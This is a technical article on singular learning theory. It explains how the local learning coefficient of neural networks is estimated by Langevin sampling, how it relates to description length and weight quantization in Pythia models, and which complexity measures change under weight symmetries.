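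A theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, but finding them for a realistic network is infeasible. Mathematicians know the exact local learning coefficient for only a few families of models. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) adds formulas for shallow networks with quadratic activations, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds for a wider class of small networks.

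The LLC also depends on how an architecture represents a function. Lau and colleagues show this with a model that has a single weight w and computes w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. At w = 0 the model computes the lookup table, and the excess loss nearby grows as w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. At w = 1 it computes the identity, and the loss nearby is quadratic, so λ = 1/2. The lookup table has much higher Kolmogorov complexity but a lower λ. They call the example contrived because a real network's weights define an algorithm rather than just choosing between two ready-made ones. They conjecture that the LLC may depend less on the architecture in real networks.

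### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near w* with probability density proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w)), where L_n is the average loss on n training examples and β is the inverse temperature. A larger nβ concentrates the samples on weights with lower loss.

The average excess loss of these samples gives λ. If V(ε) = cε^λ, the volume with an excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Multiplying this by the sampling weight exp(−nβε) gives a gamma distribution for the excess loss, with a mean of λ/(nβ). The estimator multiplies the measured mean by nβ:

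λ̂ = nβ × (average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*))

We can check this on a quadratic bowl with excess loss ½(a₁w₁² + … + a_d w_d²), where the aᵢ are the curvatures. The sampling density is a product of bell curves, and wᵢ has variance 1/(nβaᵢ). Each direction adds ½aᵢ × 1/(nβaᵢ) = 1/(2nβ) to the average excess loss. The total over d directions is d/(2nβ), so the estimator returns d/2. The curvatures cancel because the samples spread less in steep directions.

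To get the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary training with added noise. It starts at w* and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of training data.
2. Change the weights by (η/2) × (−nβ × gradient + γ(w* − w)), where η is the step size. The term with γ pulls the weights back towards w*.
3. Add Gaussian noise with variance η to every weight.
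4. Record the loss, but ignore an initial stretch of the chain, called the burn-in.

### What the settings do

The theoretically recommended value is β = 1/log n, which gives nβ ≈ 4,600 for 50,000 training examples. Any fixed multiple of this β also works in the limit of infinite data. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains that researchers often use other temperatures because SGLD then behaves better. At any finite nβ, the estimate can be wrong even with perfect sampling. For the cross-shaped region in the table, perfect sampling would give 0.41 at nβ = 10,000 and 0.31 at nβ = 30, while the true value is 0.5. An estimate is therefore more credible if it barely changes over a wide range of temperatures.

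The localisation strength γ keeps the samples near w*, but it also affects the result. In a quadratic bowl, a direction with curvature a contributes

½ × nβa / (nβa + γ)

to the estimate. This is close to ½ if a is much larger than γ/(nβ) and close to zero if a is much smaller. The estimator therefore roughly counts the directions whose curvature exceeds γ/(nβ), whereas the true λ of the bowl doesn't depend on the curvatures at all. Too large a γ makes the samples insensitive to the loss, while too small a γ lets them drift to a different region. When chains misbehave, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 and reducing the step size instead.

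Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too large, the chain becomes unstable, and the estimate is too high or isn't a number. If it is too small, the samples haven't spread far enough by the end of the chain, and the estimate is too low. As a check, they calculate how often a more exact sampling method, which can reject steps, would have accepted the steps SGLD took. They aim for an average of 90 to 95%. A lower rate means the steps are too large.

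A chain should run until the loss stops rising, and the estimate should use only the later samples. Even a slow upward drift can mean the estimate is far too low. The required length depends on the curvature, since in a quadratic bowl the samples need about 1/(η × nβ × a) steps to spread out in a direction with curvature a. For the classifier ResNet18, Lau and colleagues used η = 2 × 10⁻⁷, γ = 1 and chains of up to 3,000 steps. At the theoretical temperature, this γ would allow every direction with a curvature above about 0.0002 to count, but 3,000 steps are only enough for directions with a curvature above about 0.4, so the chain length determines which directions count, not γ.

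Researchers find settings by trial. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports sweeping over settings for small transformers trained on regression problems, then inspecting the recorded losses. The final settings were nβ = 30, γ = 0.01 and eight chains of 4,000 steps, with the first 2,500 steps discarded.

### Negative estimates and the choice of baseline

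The true λ is never negative, but the estimate is negative whenever the samples have a lower average loss than w*. This can happen because the chain has moved to a better region, or because w* was not a minimum, which is common in the middle of training. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates that for a linear loss with gradient g, the estimator returns −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. With nβ = 5,000, γ = 100 and ‖g‖ = 0.01, the estimate is −25.

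A slope can therefore distort an estimate that still looks normal. For example, if the slope contributes −25 and other directions contribute 100, the estimate is 75. Shorter chains or a larger γ can eliminate negative values, but the samples may then explore too little. In the ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues removed the negative and diverging estimates by hand and report that these were rare.

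In 2019, Imai proposed an estimator of λ that does not use the loss at w* as a baseline. The gamma distribution above has variance λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance of the sampled losses by (nβ)² gives λ. This estimator is still sensitive to slopes, and the slope in the example would add 25 to the estimate instead of subtracting 25.

The variance estimator also picks up noise from the batches, since the measured loss varies from batch to batch even when the weights stay the same. Cai corrects for this by measuring the loss at each sampled weight vector on several independent batches and subtracting the variance that comes from the batches. In small networks trained on MNIST, batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected value after 40 passes through the data. In all five training runs, the corrected value fell and later rose again, while the uncorrected value kept falling between passes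 40 and 100. The correction removes only measurement noise, so it doesn't fix errors from a chain that is too short or steps that are too large.

### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks are the largest networks for which the true λ is known. Lau and colleagues generated more than 500, with about 1,000 to 100 million weights, and their estimates closely matched the values from Aoyagi's formula. The match was just as close when w* came from ordinary training instead of being an exact optimum.

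This test is imperfect because the formula gives the lowest λ among all optimal weights, and the λ at the tested weights may be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, avoided this problem by constructing weights whose exact λ they could calculate. They then compared SGLD with four other sampling methods. Every method had an average error near zero at some step size, but many SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes where SGLD's average error was near zero. A variant called RMSProp-SGLD, which adjusts the step for each weight to the size of recent gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked networks in the correct order more often.

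The errors depended on where in weight space the chain started. SGLD's estimates were too low at the weights with the lowest λ but accurate at more typical optimal weights, where RMSProp-SGLD's estimates were too high. A difference between two networks' estimates may therefore come partly from the sampler. Hitchcock and Hoogland still prefer RMSProp-SGLD, partly because its failures are easy to notice. If the steps are too large, it returns values far above d/2 or no number at all, while SGLD can return a plausible but wrong value. They saw the same advantage in a small language model, where RMSProp-SGLD, unlike SGLD, gave consistent curves over training.

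In deep linear networks, λ is always half the number of directions that are not flat, so losses like w⁴ never occur. The estimator's success on these networks therefore doesn't show that it works where counting flat directions gives the wrong λ. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn against extrapolating from these networks for this reason.

SGLD also lacks mathematical guarantees here. The usual convergence proofs assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance from the minimum, or restrict its growth in some other way. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than that. For example, if the loss is w⁴ and we ignore the noise and the pull towards w*, each step multiplies w by 1 − 2ηnβw². Once w² exceeds 1/(ηnβ), every step lands farther from zero than the one before, and the chain diverges. With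 the ResNet18 settings and the theoretical temperature, this would only happen beyond about |w| = 33, which may be why short chains that start at the minimum often work. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem.

The theory of the estimator also has a gap. Watanabe's proof assumes that the samples stay inside a bounded region, but the pull towards w* only makes distant samples unlikely. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimator still converges to λ if γ is suitable.

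### How the estimate responds to training

For ordinary networks, researchers can only check whether the estimates behave as a complexity measure should. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2, batch sizes from 16 to 1,024 and momentum from 0 to 0.9. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. Penalizing large weights also lowered the estimates. These differences would not have been visible in the training loss, which reached zero in most runs.

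The pattern is consistent, but it may not reflect λ. Lau and colleagues used the same sampling settings within each set of experiments. With fixed settings, a network whose loss surface curves more gently overall has fewer directions above the cut-off, so it gets a lower estimate even if its λ is the same. High learning rates and small batches may well lead to gentler curvature, in which case a simpler measure of flatness might show the same pattern.

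Lau and colleagues also trained a network with 1.9 million weights on MNIST, 80 times with each of two optimisers. The estimates were all around 1,000, about a thousandth of d/2, and varied little between runs. They were lower for entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find broad low-loss regions. This is reassuring, though any measure of breadth should show the same difference.

### Why the estimates for large language models are so low

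In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC for Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, to compare it with how well the models compress. A single estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU. The estimates were only in the hundreds, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They also report that the result depends on the temperature in a way they don't fully understand, and that the theoretical temperature didn't give stable estimates.

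The choice of nβ = 30 largely explains the low values. The estimate is 30 times the average excess loss, so an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks' loss was on average 3.3 nats per token higher than the trained network's. For comparison, a model that gives 50,000 possible tokens equal probability has a loss of 10.8 nats per token. An estimate of one million would require an average excess loss of about 33,000 nats per token, which no reasonable sampling run would produce. With nβ = 30, the estimator can hardly return more than a few hundred, however large the model is.

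λ is also defined in the limit of small ε, and an excess loss of several nats is far from that limit. At the theoretical temperature, a dataset of 100 million text sequences would give nβ ≈ 5.4 million. A λ of one million would correspond to an average excess loss of only 0.18 nats.

The other settings probably lower the estimates further. Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300, so by the formula for a quadratic bowl, directions with curvature well below 300/30 = 10 contribute almost nothing to the estimate. Their chains also had only 100 or 200 steps. These figures are rough because their sampler rescales the steps for each weight.

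For these reasons, Urdshals and colleagues compare estimates only for the same model at different points in training, using the same settings each time. They assume that the error from the temperature doesn't distort these comparisons. This is plausible if the loss surface changes little between the two points, but its curvature can change a good deal during training. The assumption can't be tested against the true λ of a large language model, because λ isn't known for any of them.

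*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) points out two further problems with earlier estimates at this scale. Researchers had no standard for how far the samples may move the weights, and they had not separated the LLC estimate from the Fisher information, an older measure of how strongly a model's predictions respond to small changes in its weights. The Fisher information describes curvature, which does not affect λ in a regular model, so if it accounted for most of the differences between estimates, those differences would be weak evidence of differences in λ.

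## When do code lengths and the learning coefficient agree?

Comparing λ with a code length requires fixing the number of examples n. More examples justify a more precise description of the weights, which takes roughly λ log₂ n bits. This estimate matches the lengths of two-part and prequential codes to within about a bit for simple statistical models, but for neural networks the match depends on assumptions that are rarely met in practice.

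### A biased coin

Suppose a bent coin lands heads in 700 of 1,000 flips. Sending the results to a receiver who already knows this share would take 881.3 bits. If the receiver doesn't know it, the message needs a few more bits, and we can calculate how many in several ways.

For a two-part code, the sender and receiver agree on 32 evenly spaced values for the coin's bias. The sender needs 5 bits to name the closest one, 0.703, and the small rounding error adds 0.03 bits to the code for the flips. With only 8 values, naming one would take 3 bits, but the larger rounding errors would add 4.5 bits on average. With 1,024 values, naming one would take 10 bits, and the extra precision would save almost nothing. The best spacing for n flips is about 1/√n.

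In a prequential code, the sender predicts each flip from the earlier ones. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(i + 2) after h heads in i flips, as if the coin had already landed once on each side. Encoding all the flips this way takes 886.1 bits.

A guess at the bias that is off by δ raises the average loss by about δ²/0.42 nats per flip, so the guesses with excess loss below ε form an interval of width about 1.3√ε. This width scales as ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.

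| Method | Bits beyond 881.3 |
|---|---|
| Two-part code with 32 values | 5.03 |
| Prequential code with Laplace's rule | 4.78 |
| Code with the smallest worst-case regret | 5.3 |
| λ log₂ n | 4.98 |

The third row comes from *Higher-order asymptotics for the parametric complexity* (2015), which derives the expansion (d/2) log(n/2π) plus a constant for a model with d parameters. This code is easy to compute for a coin but not for a network, because that would require fitting the network to every possible dataset.

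The rows differ by constants that don't grow with n, and each would rise by about one bit with four times as many flips. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) states more generally that, for sufficiently regular models with k parameters, all the standard codes of this kind exceed the best fit in hindsight by at most (k/2) log n plus a constant.

### Why a Bayesian code takes λ log n extra bits

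Laplace's rule is an example of Bayesian prediction. If we start with every bias equally likely and update these probabilities after each flip, then after h heads in i flips, the average predicted probability of heads on the next flip is exactly (h + 1)/(i + 2).

The same construction works for any model. A Bayesian mixture code assigns the whole dataset the average of the probabilities that all weight vectors give it, weighted by a prior. By the chain rule of probability, this average is a product with one factor per data item:

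p(y₁, …, y_n) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_n | y₁, …, y_(n−1))

Each factor is the prediction for the next item, averaged over the weights that are still plausible given the earlier items. The mixture code is therefore a prequential code with Bayesian predictions, and the two code lengths are exactly equal.

The length of this code, −log p(y₁, …, y_n), is called the Bayes free energy. Watanabe's theory gives its expansion for large n as

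free energy ≈ nS + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

where S is the average cost per item under the true distribution, and m is the multiplicity from the volume formula. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, describes this as replacing half the number of parameters with λ. He also covers models that can't represent the true distribution, for which the best available weights set the baseline.

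The λ log n term arises because n examples rule out most weights whose excess loss is well above 1/n. The surviving share of the prior is about V(1/n), or n^(−λ) if m = 1, and singling out that share takes a code length of λ log n. The global coefficient appears because the prior covers all weights. If the prior covers only a small ball around one set of trained weights, the local coefficient replaces it.

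The expansion also predicts the shape of the learning curve. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) derives the expected excess loss on the next item as the difference between the free energies for n + 1 and n items, which is about λ/n. After 1,000 flips of the coin, for example, the next flip takes about 0.0005 nats more to encode than it would if the bias were known. Summing λ/i over n items gives about λ ln n again, so the area that measures prequential regret also grows as λ ln n. *Stochastic complexity of Bayesian networks* (2012) uses the same two formulas for Bayesian networks, another family of singular models.

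For the product of two 100 × 100 matrices in the previous section, λ was 4,200. With a million examples, λ log₂ n is about 84,000 bits. Replacing λ with half the number of weights, or 10,000, would give about 199,000 bits.

The weights that give the shortest code can change with n, because the total code length for each candidate region is about n × loss + λ ln n. Suppose region A's λ is 100 lower than region B's, but its loss is 0.001 nats higher. A gives the shorter code up to about 1.4 million examples, and B does after that. The description length of the best model jumps at the switch, although neither region has changed. Urdshals and colleagues call such changes phase transitions. In a regular model, λ is d/2 everywhere, so differences in complexity between regions affect only the lower-order terms.

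These formulas hold for large n, and even thousands of examples can be too few. For the modular-addition transformer, λ = d/2 would give a regret of 1.35 million bits, but encoding its 3,831 training labels without any model takes only about 26,000 bits. A sensible prequential code won't be much longer than that, so the formula could apply at this n only if λ were below about 2,200. Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models*, similarly argue that parameter count is poorly justified as a complexity measure when it exceeds the number of examples.

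A dataset of n examples also can't resolve directions in weight space whose curvature is far below 1/n. Each such direction adds almost nothing to the code length, even though it adds 1/2 to λ. The post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* disputes that the infinite-data λ controls free energy and generalisation in the cases people care about, though it considers sampling near trained weights useful. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* recommends describing the measured quantities in terms such as free energy and heat capacity, without assuming that they have reached the singular limit.

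### A two-part code for singular models

A Bayesian mixture never names a particular model, so the expansion alone doesn't show that one can describe a single good network in about λ log n. Urdshals and colleagues proved in October 2025 that a two-part code can do this. An earlier post, *Simple versus short*, had suggested that singular learning theory could put MDL for neural networks on a correct footing. Their code works as follows:

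1. The sender and receiver share a finite list of probability distributions. Every distribution the network can represent lies within a divergence of ε from some entry.
2. Each entry gets a probability roughly equal to the share of weight space that comes within ε of it. If the volume of this region is V and the whole weight space has volume W, the codeword takes log(W/V).
3. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best, transmits the codeword of the nearest entry, and then encodes the data with that entry.
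4. The tolerance ε is set to a/n for some constant a. Using the entry instead of the true distribution then adds only a bounded number of bits over the whole dataset.
5. By the volume formula, the codeword takes λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded term.

Choosing ε involves the same trade-off as spacing the coin's 32 values. A coarser list would add a growing number of bits to the data part. A finer one would lengthen the codeword without shortening the data part by a comparable amount, because the best fit is already off by about 1/n.

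The hardest step is bounding the volume around the chosen entry, because that entry changes with the data and with ε. Urdshals and colleagues show that this volume lies between two volumes around the true distribution, whose tolerances are fixed multiples of ε. Multiplying ε by a constant doesn't change the exponent, so the volume around the chosen entry has the same λ as the volume around the true distribution.

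The theorem assumes that the network can represent the true distribution exactly and that the examples are independent draws from it. It also assumes that the set of outcomes is finite and that every distribution in the model gives each outcome at least some fixed positive probability. The modular-addition task violates this last condition because its true distribution gives wrong answers zero probability.

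For language models, Urdshals and colleagues treat a whole context of text as one example, which makes independence more plausible. But the bounded term may then be too large to ignore. With 50,000 possible tokens and 2,048 positions, some sequence must have a probability of at most 50,000^(−2,048). The proof therefore determines the volume only to within about 32,000λ bits, whereas the leading term for 100 million sequences is 27λ bits. The true error may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

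The proof also doesn't provide a practical compressor, because to build the codebook, the sender and receiver would both need to know the volume of weight space near every entry, which nobody can calculate for a realistic network.

The code gives short codewords to distributions that many weight settings produce, and this can happen for reasons other than needing few parameters. In the discussion of *Simple versus short*, a commenter describes a network with one layer that corrects disturbances in earlier ones. Errors in the earlier weights then hardly affect the output, so the low-loss region is larger. Such a network could have a shorter codeword than one without the correcting layer, despite the extra layer.

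### Networks trained by gradient descent

A practical prequential code predicts with one trained network at each step rather than an average over all plausible weights. This affects the code length even in very simple models. *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* analyses codes that predict each item with the single best-fitting parameter so far. Their extra length is (1/2) ln n times the ratio of the data's actual variance to the variance the model assumes.

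Suppose the model is a bell curve with a fixed variance of 1 and an unknown mean, but the data have a variance of 4. After 1,000 measurements, a Bayesian code takes about 5 bits more than the best fit, while the code that uses the single best estimate takes about 20 bits more. This problem does not arise for the coin, because the bias determines the variance of independent flips. The paper conjectures that no other way of choosing a single parameter within the model would fix the problem in general. Bayesian averaging does not have this problem because the average of several bell curves is not itself one of the bell curves in the model.

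In singular models, the two kinds of prediction can differ even when the model is correct. In Watanabe's theory, n times the excess loss of the best-fitting weights approaches a random variable whose average need not equal λ. A prequential code that always used the best fit would therefore have an excess length proportional to log n, possibly with a factor larger than λ.

Networks trained by gradient descent may not be the best fit either. They may settle in a region that Bayesian averaging would give little weight to, or training may stop too early. As with the modular-addition network, stopping too early makes the prequential code longer but doesn't affect the model's λ.

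The baselines also differ. The free-energy expansion subtracts the code length of the data under the true distribution, while prequential regret subtracts the final network's training loss. Regret therefore includes any label noise that the network memorises and can grow in proportion to n however small λ is. Excess description length avoids this particular mismatch.

### When the loss falls as a power of the data

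Regret grows as log n only if the excess loss falls in proportion to 1/n. Suppose it falls more slowly, as c × n^(−a) with a between 0 and 1, and the final network has the same average loss on the training data as on new data. Adding up the next-item losses and subtracting the final loss gives

R ≈ c × a/(1 − a) × n^(1−a)

The next table shows what this means if the dataset grows from one million to 100 million examples.

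| Excess loss after n examples | Growth of regret | Increase in regret |
|---|---|---|
| proportional to 1/n² | levels off | almost none |
| proportional to 1/n | log n | 1.3-fold |
| proportional to n^(−0.5) | n^0.5 | 10-fold |
| proportional to n^(−0.3) | n^0.7 | 25-fold |

In the last two rows, no fixed λ can describe the regret. If one fits λ log n to short stretches of the curve, the fitted λ keeps rising as n grows.

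Slow decay is easy to produce. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) notes that the error of finite-dimensional models typically falls as n^(−1/2) or n^(−1), and constructs a toy model in which it falls as n^(−β) for any positive β. Suppose a learner memorises unrelated yes-or-no facts, and the k-th fact comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k². Unlike someone estimating a coin's bias, who only refines one number, this learner keeps meeting new facts. It has met about 138 different facts after 10,000 questions and 1,380 after a million. Each new fact takes one bit and repeated ones take none, so the regret grows as √n.

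In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby distinguish three cases by the growth of predictive information, which is the mutual information between the past and future of a sequence. Predictive information stays finite in some cases. It grows logarithmically when there is a finite number of parameters to learn, and it can grow as a power law when there are infinitely many, as in learning an arbitrary smooth function.

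*Complexity Through Nonextensivity* connects these cases to the volume of good models. Predictive information grows logarithmically if the density of models shrinks as a power of the distance from the truth, but it can grow as a power of n if the density shrinks much faster. For example, suppose the volume is V(ε) = e^(−1/ε). A two-part code with tolerance ε then takes about 1/ε nats for the model and nε extra nats for the data. The total is smallest at ε = 1/√n, where it is 2√n nats.

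This need not contradict Watanabe's theorem, under which V(ε) for any fixed network with a smooth enough loss shrinks as ε^λ, up to a logarithmic factor, once ε is small enough. Reaching such a small ε may require far more data than anyone has. If λ is one million, the formula λ/n gives an excess loss of 1 nat per example after a million examples, so the asymptotic regime has hardly begun. Over the range that training covers, the volume can shrink much faster than ε^λ for any modest λ, as more weights begin to affect the loss.

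Some evidence suggests that text belongs to the power-law case. *Predictive Information* reports that predictive information grows roughly as N^(1/2) in texts of N letters. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) used four language models to estimate the information shared by neighbouring stretches of text, and found power laws over three orders of magnitude in length. The exponents were about 0.6 to 0.65 for books and 0.56 to 0.62 for scientific documents. These exponents describe how information grows with the length of a passage, not with the amount of training data, so they don't measure training regret.

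*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts that the loss falls with the amount of training data D as D^(−γ/(2β)), where γ describes how fast uncertainty about the next token falls with longer context, and β how fast correlations weaken with distance. The prediction holds if the model quickly learns whatever lies within its current effective context. In that case, if γ is less than 2β, the regret should grow as a power of D.

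### The Pythia experiments

Urdshals and colleagues also tested whether the estimated LLC tracks compressibility in practice. They used the same Pythia models as before, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights and were all trained on the same text in the same order. To follow the models over time, they used checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They omitted later checkpoints because training seemed to become unstable.

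For each checkpoint, they rounded the weights to n_q evenly spaced values between −r and r, and set any weight outside this range to the nearest end. They chose r to minimise the rounded model's loss. Their measure, the critical n_q, is the smallest n_q that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. A high critical n_q means the model is hard to compress.

Raising the loss by 0.5 nats per token increases perplexity by 65%, far more than the 1% or 3.5% that Sanyal and colleagues allow. Urdshals and colleagues chose 0.5 because the curves of loss against n_q bend near that value. Other tolerances gave curves of a similar shape.

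Over large parts of training, the critical n_q rose in a nearly straight line with the estimated LLC. The linear fits had an R² of 0.98 or more, meaning that they accounted for at least 98% of the variation among the points they included. Other ways of simplifying the weights gave weaker results:

| Change to the weights | Result |
|---|---|
| Rounding with the best range | Critical n_q rises almost linearly with the LLC on selected checkpoints |
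| Rounding with the range set by the largest weight | Critical n_q still rises, but the linear fits are worse |
| Low-rank factoring of some layers | Models mostly become harder to compress as the LLC rises, but the 6.9-billion model levels off late in training |
| Noise in proportion to each weight | Models mostly tolerate less noise as the LLC rises |
| Noise of the same size for all weights | No simple pattern |
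| Removing attention heads at random, then retraining | Loss curves too irregular for a comparison with the LLC |

Some of the weaker results have plausible explanations. Weights change in size during training, so noise of a fixed size doesn't always disturb them by the same proportion. In the smallest models, most of the weights are in the matrices that read and write tokens, which the factoring experiment didn't factor, so the compression ratio could hardly change. In the pruning experiment, the models trained for another 1,000 steps after their heads were removed, so the result also depends on how well they recovered.

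### How strong is the evidence from Pythia?

Both the LLC and the critical n_q generally rise during training. When Urdshals and colleagues plotted n_q against the training step instead of against the LLC, the curves looked much the same, so any other quantity that rose smoothly with training could also have correlated highly with n_q. The checkpoints of one model aren't independent samples, and the temperature problem described in the previous section prevents us from comparing LLC estimates between models.

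The fits also exclude some points, which the plots show as transparent. For the 14-million and 70-million models, the last checkpoint is missing because the rounding procedure failed. A fit to a chosen stretch of training shows that the relationship is nearly linear there, but doesn't test whether the relationship stays nearly linear over the whole run.

The straight line isn't quite what the theory predicts, either. Urdshals and colleagues argue informally that the number of bits per weight should be

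log₂ n_q ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

This formula is linear in the logarithm of n_q, while the fits use n_q itself. If the formula were right, n_q would grow exponentially with λ. We can't tell from the high R² which relationship is correct, because an exponential curve looks almost straight over a short range. A straight line fitted to many evenly spaced points on an exponential has an R² of 0.99 if n_q doubles between the first point and the last, and 0.97 if it quadruples.

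The formula also fails to predict the actual number of bits. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. Since λ is at most d/2, this can't exceed half a bit, but even the coarsest rounding in these experiments takes 2 bits by the paper's count. With an estimated LLC of 300 for the largest model, the formula would give 0.00000004 bits per weight. The terms it leaves out, which include the curvature of the loss, must therefore make up most of the measured length.

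The derivation has another gap. It only requires a cell of the rounding grid to have no more volume than the low-loss region, so the cell might still not fit inside. For example, if the excess loss is w₁² and doesn't depend on w₂, the low-loss region at ε = 0.0001 is a strip of length 2 and width 0.02. A square cell with the same area would be 0.2 wide, ten times the width of the strip. To benefit from the flat direction, the sender would have to round w₂ more coarsely than w₁, which a shared step size doesn't allow. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the volume condition is a surrogate.

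Curvature may explain the correlation without any change in λ. If rounding errors are small and independent, rounding with step size h raises the loss by about h²T/24, where T is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The critical n_q is then proportional to √T times the range of the weights. The LLC estimate also depends on T. By the formula for a quadratic bowl, a direction with curvature a adds about nβa/(2γ) if a is well below γ/(nβ). With the Pythia settings, this is 0.05a, so the estimate is about 0.05T if all the curvatures are well below 10.

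The two measurements would then rise together whenever the loss surface became steeper. For a fixed weight range, n_q would be proportional to the square root of the LLC estimate. A straight line fits this square-root curve with an R² of about 0.99 even if the LLC quadruples. This calculation ignores the actual sampler's short chains and rescaled steps, so it is only a possible explanation, but the published fits don't rule it out.

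*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) measures how much rounding weights to 3 or 4 bits harms language models with up to 32 billion weights, using hundreds of training checkpoints. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, the harm rose early in training, then stayed roughly constant for trillions of tokens until the learning rate began to fall near the end, when it rose sharply.

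Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a model with 160 million weights at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate at different points between 12 and 100 billion tokens, to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the amount of data. Rounding did about the same harm after each run, although some runs had used several times as much data as others. The sum of the curvatures, much like the harm from rounding, stayed fairly stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when it fell. They suspect that lower learning rates lead to steeper regions, but don't claim to have proved the cause.

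Pythia's learning rate falls gradually over most of training, so we can't separate these effects using its checkpoints. A better test would estimate the LLC in a run where the learning rate stays constant for a long time before it falls. If the LLC kept rising while the critical n_q stayed flat, their close relationship in Pythia would be a coincidence of its training schedule. If both stayed flat and then jumped together when the learning rate fell, they would clearly be related, though curvature might still be the reason.

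Changing the tolerance ε would test λ more directly, because curvature alone doesn't affect how quickly the code length grows as ε shrinks. Urdshals and colleagues tried three tolerances, but they compared only the shapes of the curves and didn't check the growth rate against λ.

No one seems to have independently replicated the Pythia comparison yet, or measured rounding, prequential regret and the LLC on the same networks. Yang and colleagues measured regret but did not estimate λ, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured rounding and curvature but neither regret nor λ. Deep linear networks would be a good place to start, since their λ is known and sampling error in the LLC would not matter.

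## Which measures change when the weights change but the function does not?

Curvature may explain why the LLC estimate and the difficulty of rounding rise together in Pythia. But one can edit the weights to change the curvature without changing any output, so curvature is not a property of the function the network computes. Such edits also change several other measures.

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output:

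f(x) = v₁ ReLU(w₁·x) + v₂ ReLU(w₂·x) + v₃ ReLU(w₃·x)

ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise, and a unit is active when its z is positive. Each of the three units has two input weights (the pair wᵢ) and one output weight vᵢ, which makes nine weights. The inputs are never negative, and the loss is the squared error. The first unit has input weights 1 and −1 and output weight 1, so it is active when the first input is larger than the second. The other two become active at different ratios of the inputs.

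Five changes leave this function as it was:

1. Permute: swap two hidden units together with all their weights.
2. Rescale: multiply a unit's input weights by a positive number c and divide its output weight by c. This works because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z).
3. Duplicate: replace a unit with two copies that each have half the output weight.
4. Add a dead unit: with input weights −1 and −1, for example, it never switches on.
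5. Widen the number format: store 16-bit weights in 32 bits each and fill the rest with zeros.

| Measure | Permute | Rescale | Duplicate | Add a dead unit | Widen the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed weight file | changes slightly | changes slightly | grows | grows | almost unchanged |
| Code with one rounding step for all weights | unchanged | can grow | grows | grows | unchanged |
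| Noisy-weight code | unchanged | changes | grows | grows slightly | unchanged |
| Sum of curvatures | unchanged | can grow without limit | changes | unchanged | unchanged |
| True LLC (λ) | unchanged | unchanged | rises from 3 to 3⅓ | unchanged | unchanged |
| Estimated LLC | unchanged | can change | changes | almost unchanged | unchanged |
| Prequential length, final weights edited | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
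| Prequential length, starting weights edited | unchanged | changes | changes | unchanged | can change slightly |

### Reordering the hidden units

Specifying one of the six possible orders of three hidden units takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. For the 512 units of the modular-addition transformer, it takes about 3,900 bits. A code that treats the weights as independent draws has the same length for every order, but that length still includes these bits because the receiver gets the units in one particular order. A measure can therefore be invariant to reordering and still count information that doesn't affect the output.

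If C equally probable weight vectors give the same function, a code that doesn't distinguish between them can be log₂ C bits shorter (He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato, 2024, *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs*). Basu and Varshney (2018), in *Universal and Succinct Source Coding of Deep Neural Networks*, prove a result of this kind for reordered units whose weights take only a few values. They note that the saving, about log₂ N! bits for N units, is a smaller share of the total in wider layers because the number of weights grows faster. If N units have N one-bit weights each, the order accounts for about 22% of the bits at N = 10 and 1.5% at N = 512.

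General-purpose codecs respond to the order because they look for repeated byte strings. Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, tried eight random orders of 32 hidden units from the language model Qwen3. All eight made the zstd-compressed file shorter, by 18 to 92 bytes. The order of 32 units carries only about 15 bytes of information, so these differences must come mostly from how the codec happens to divide the file.

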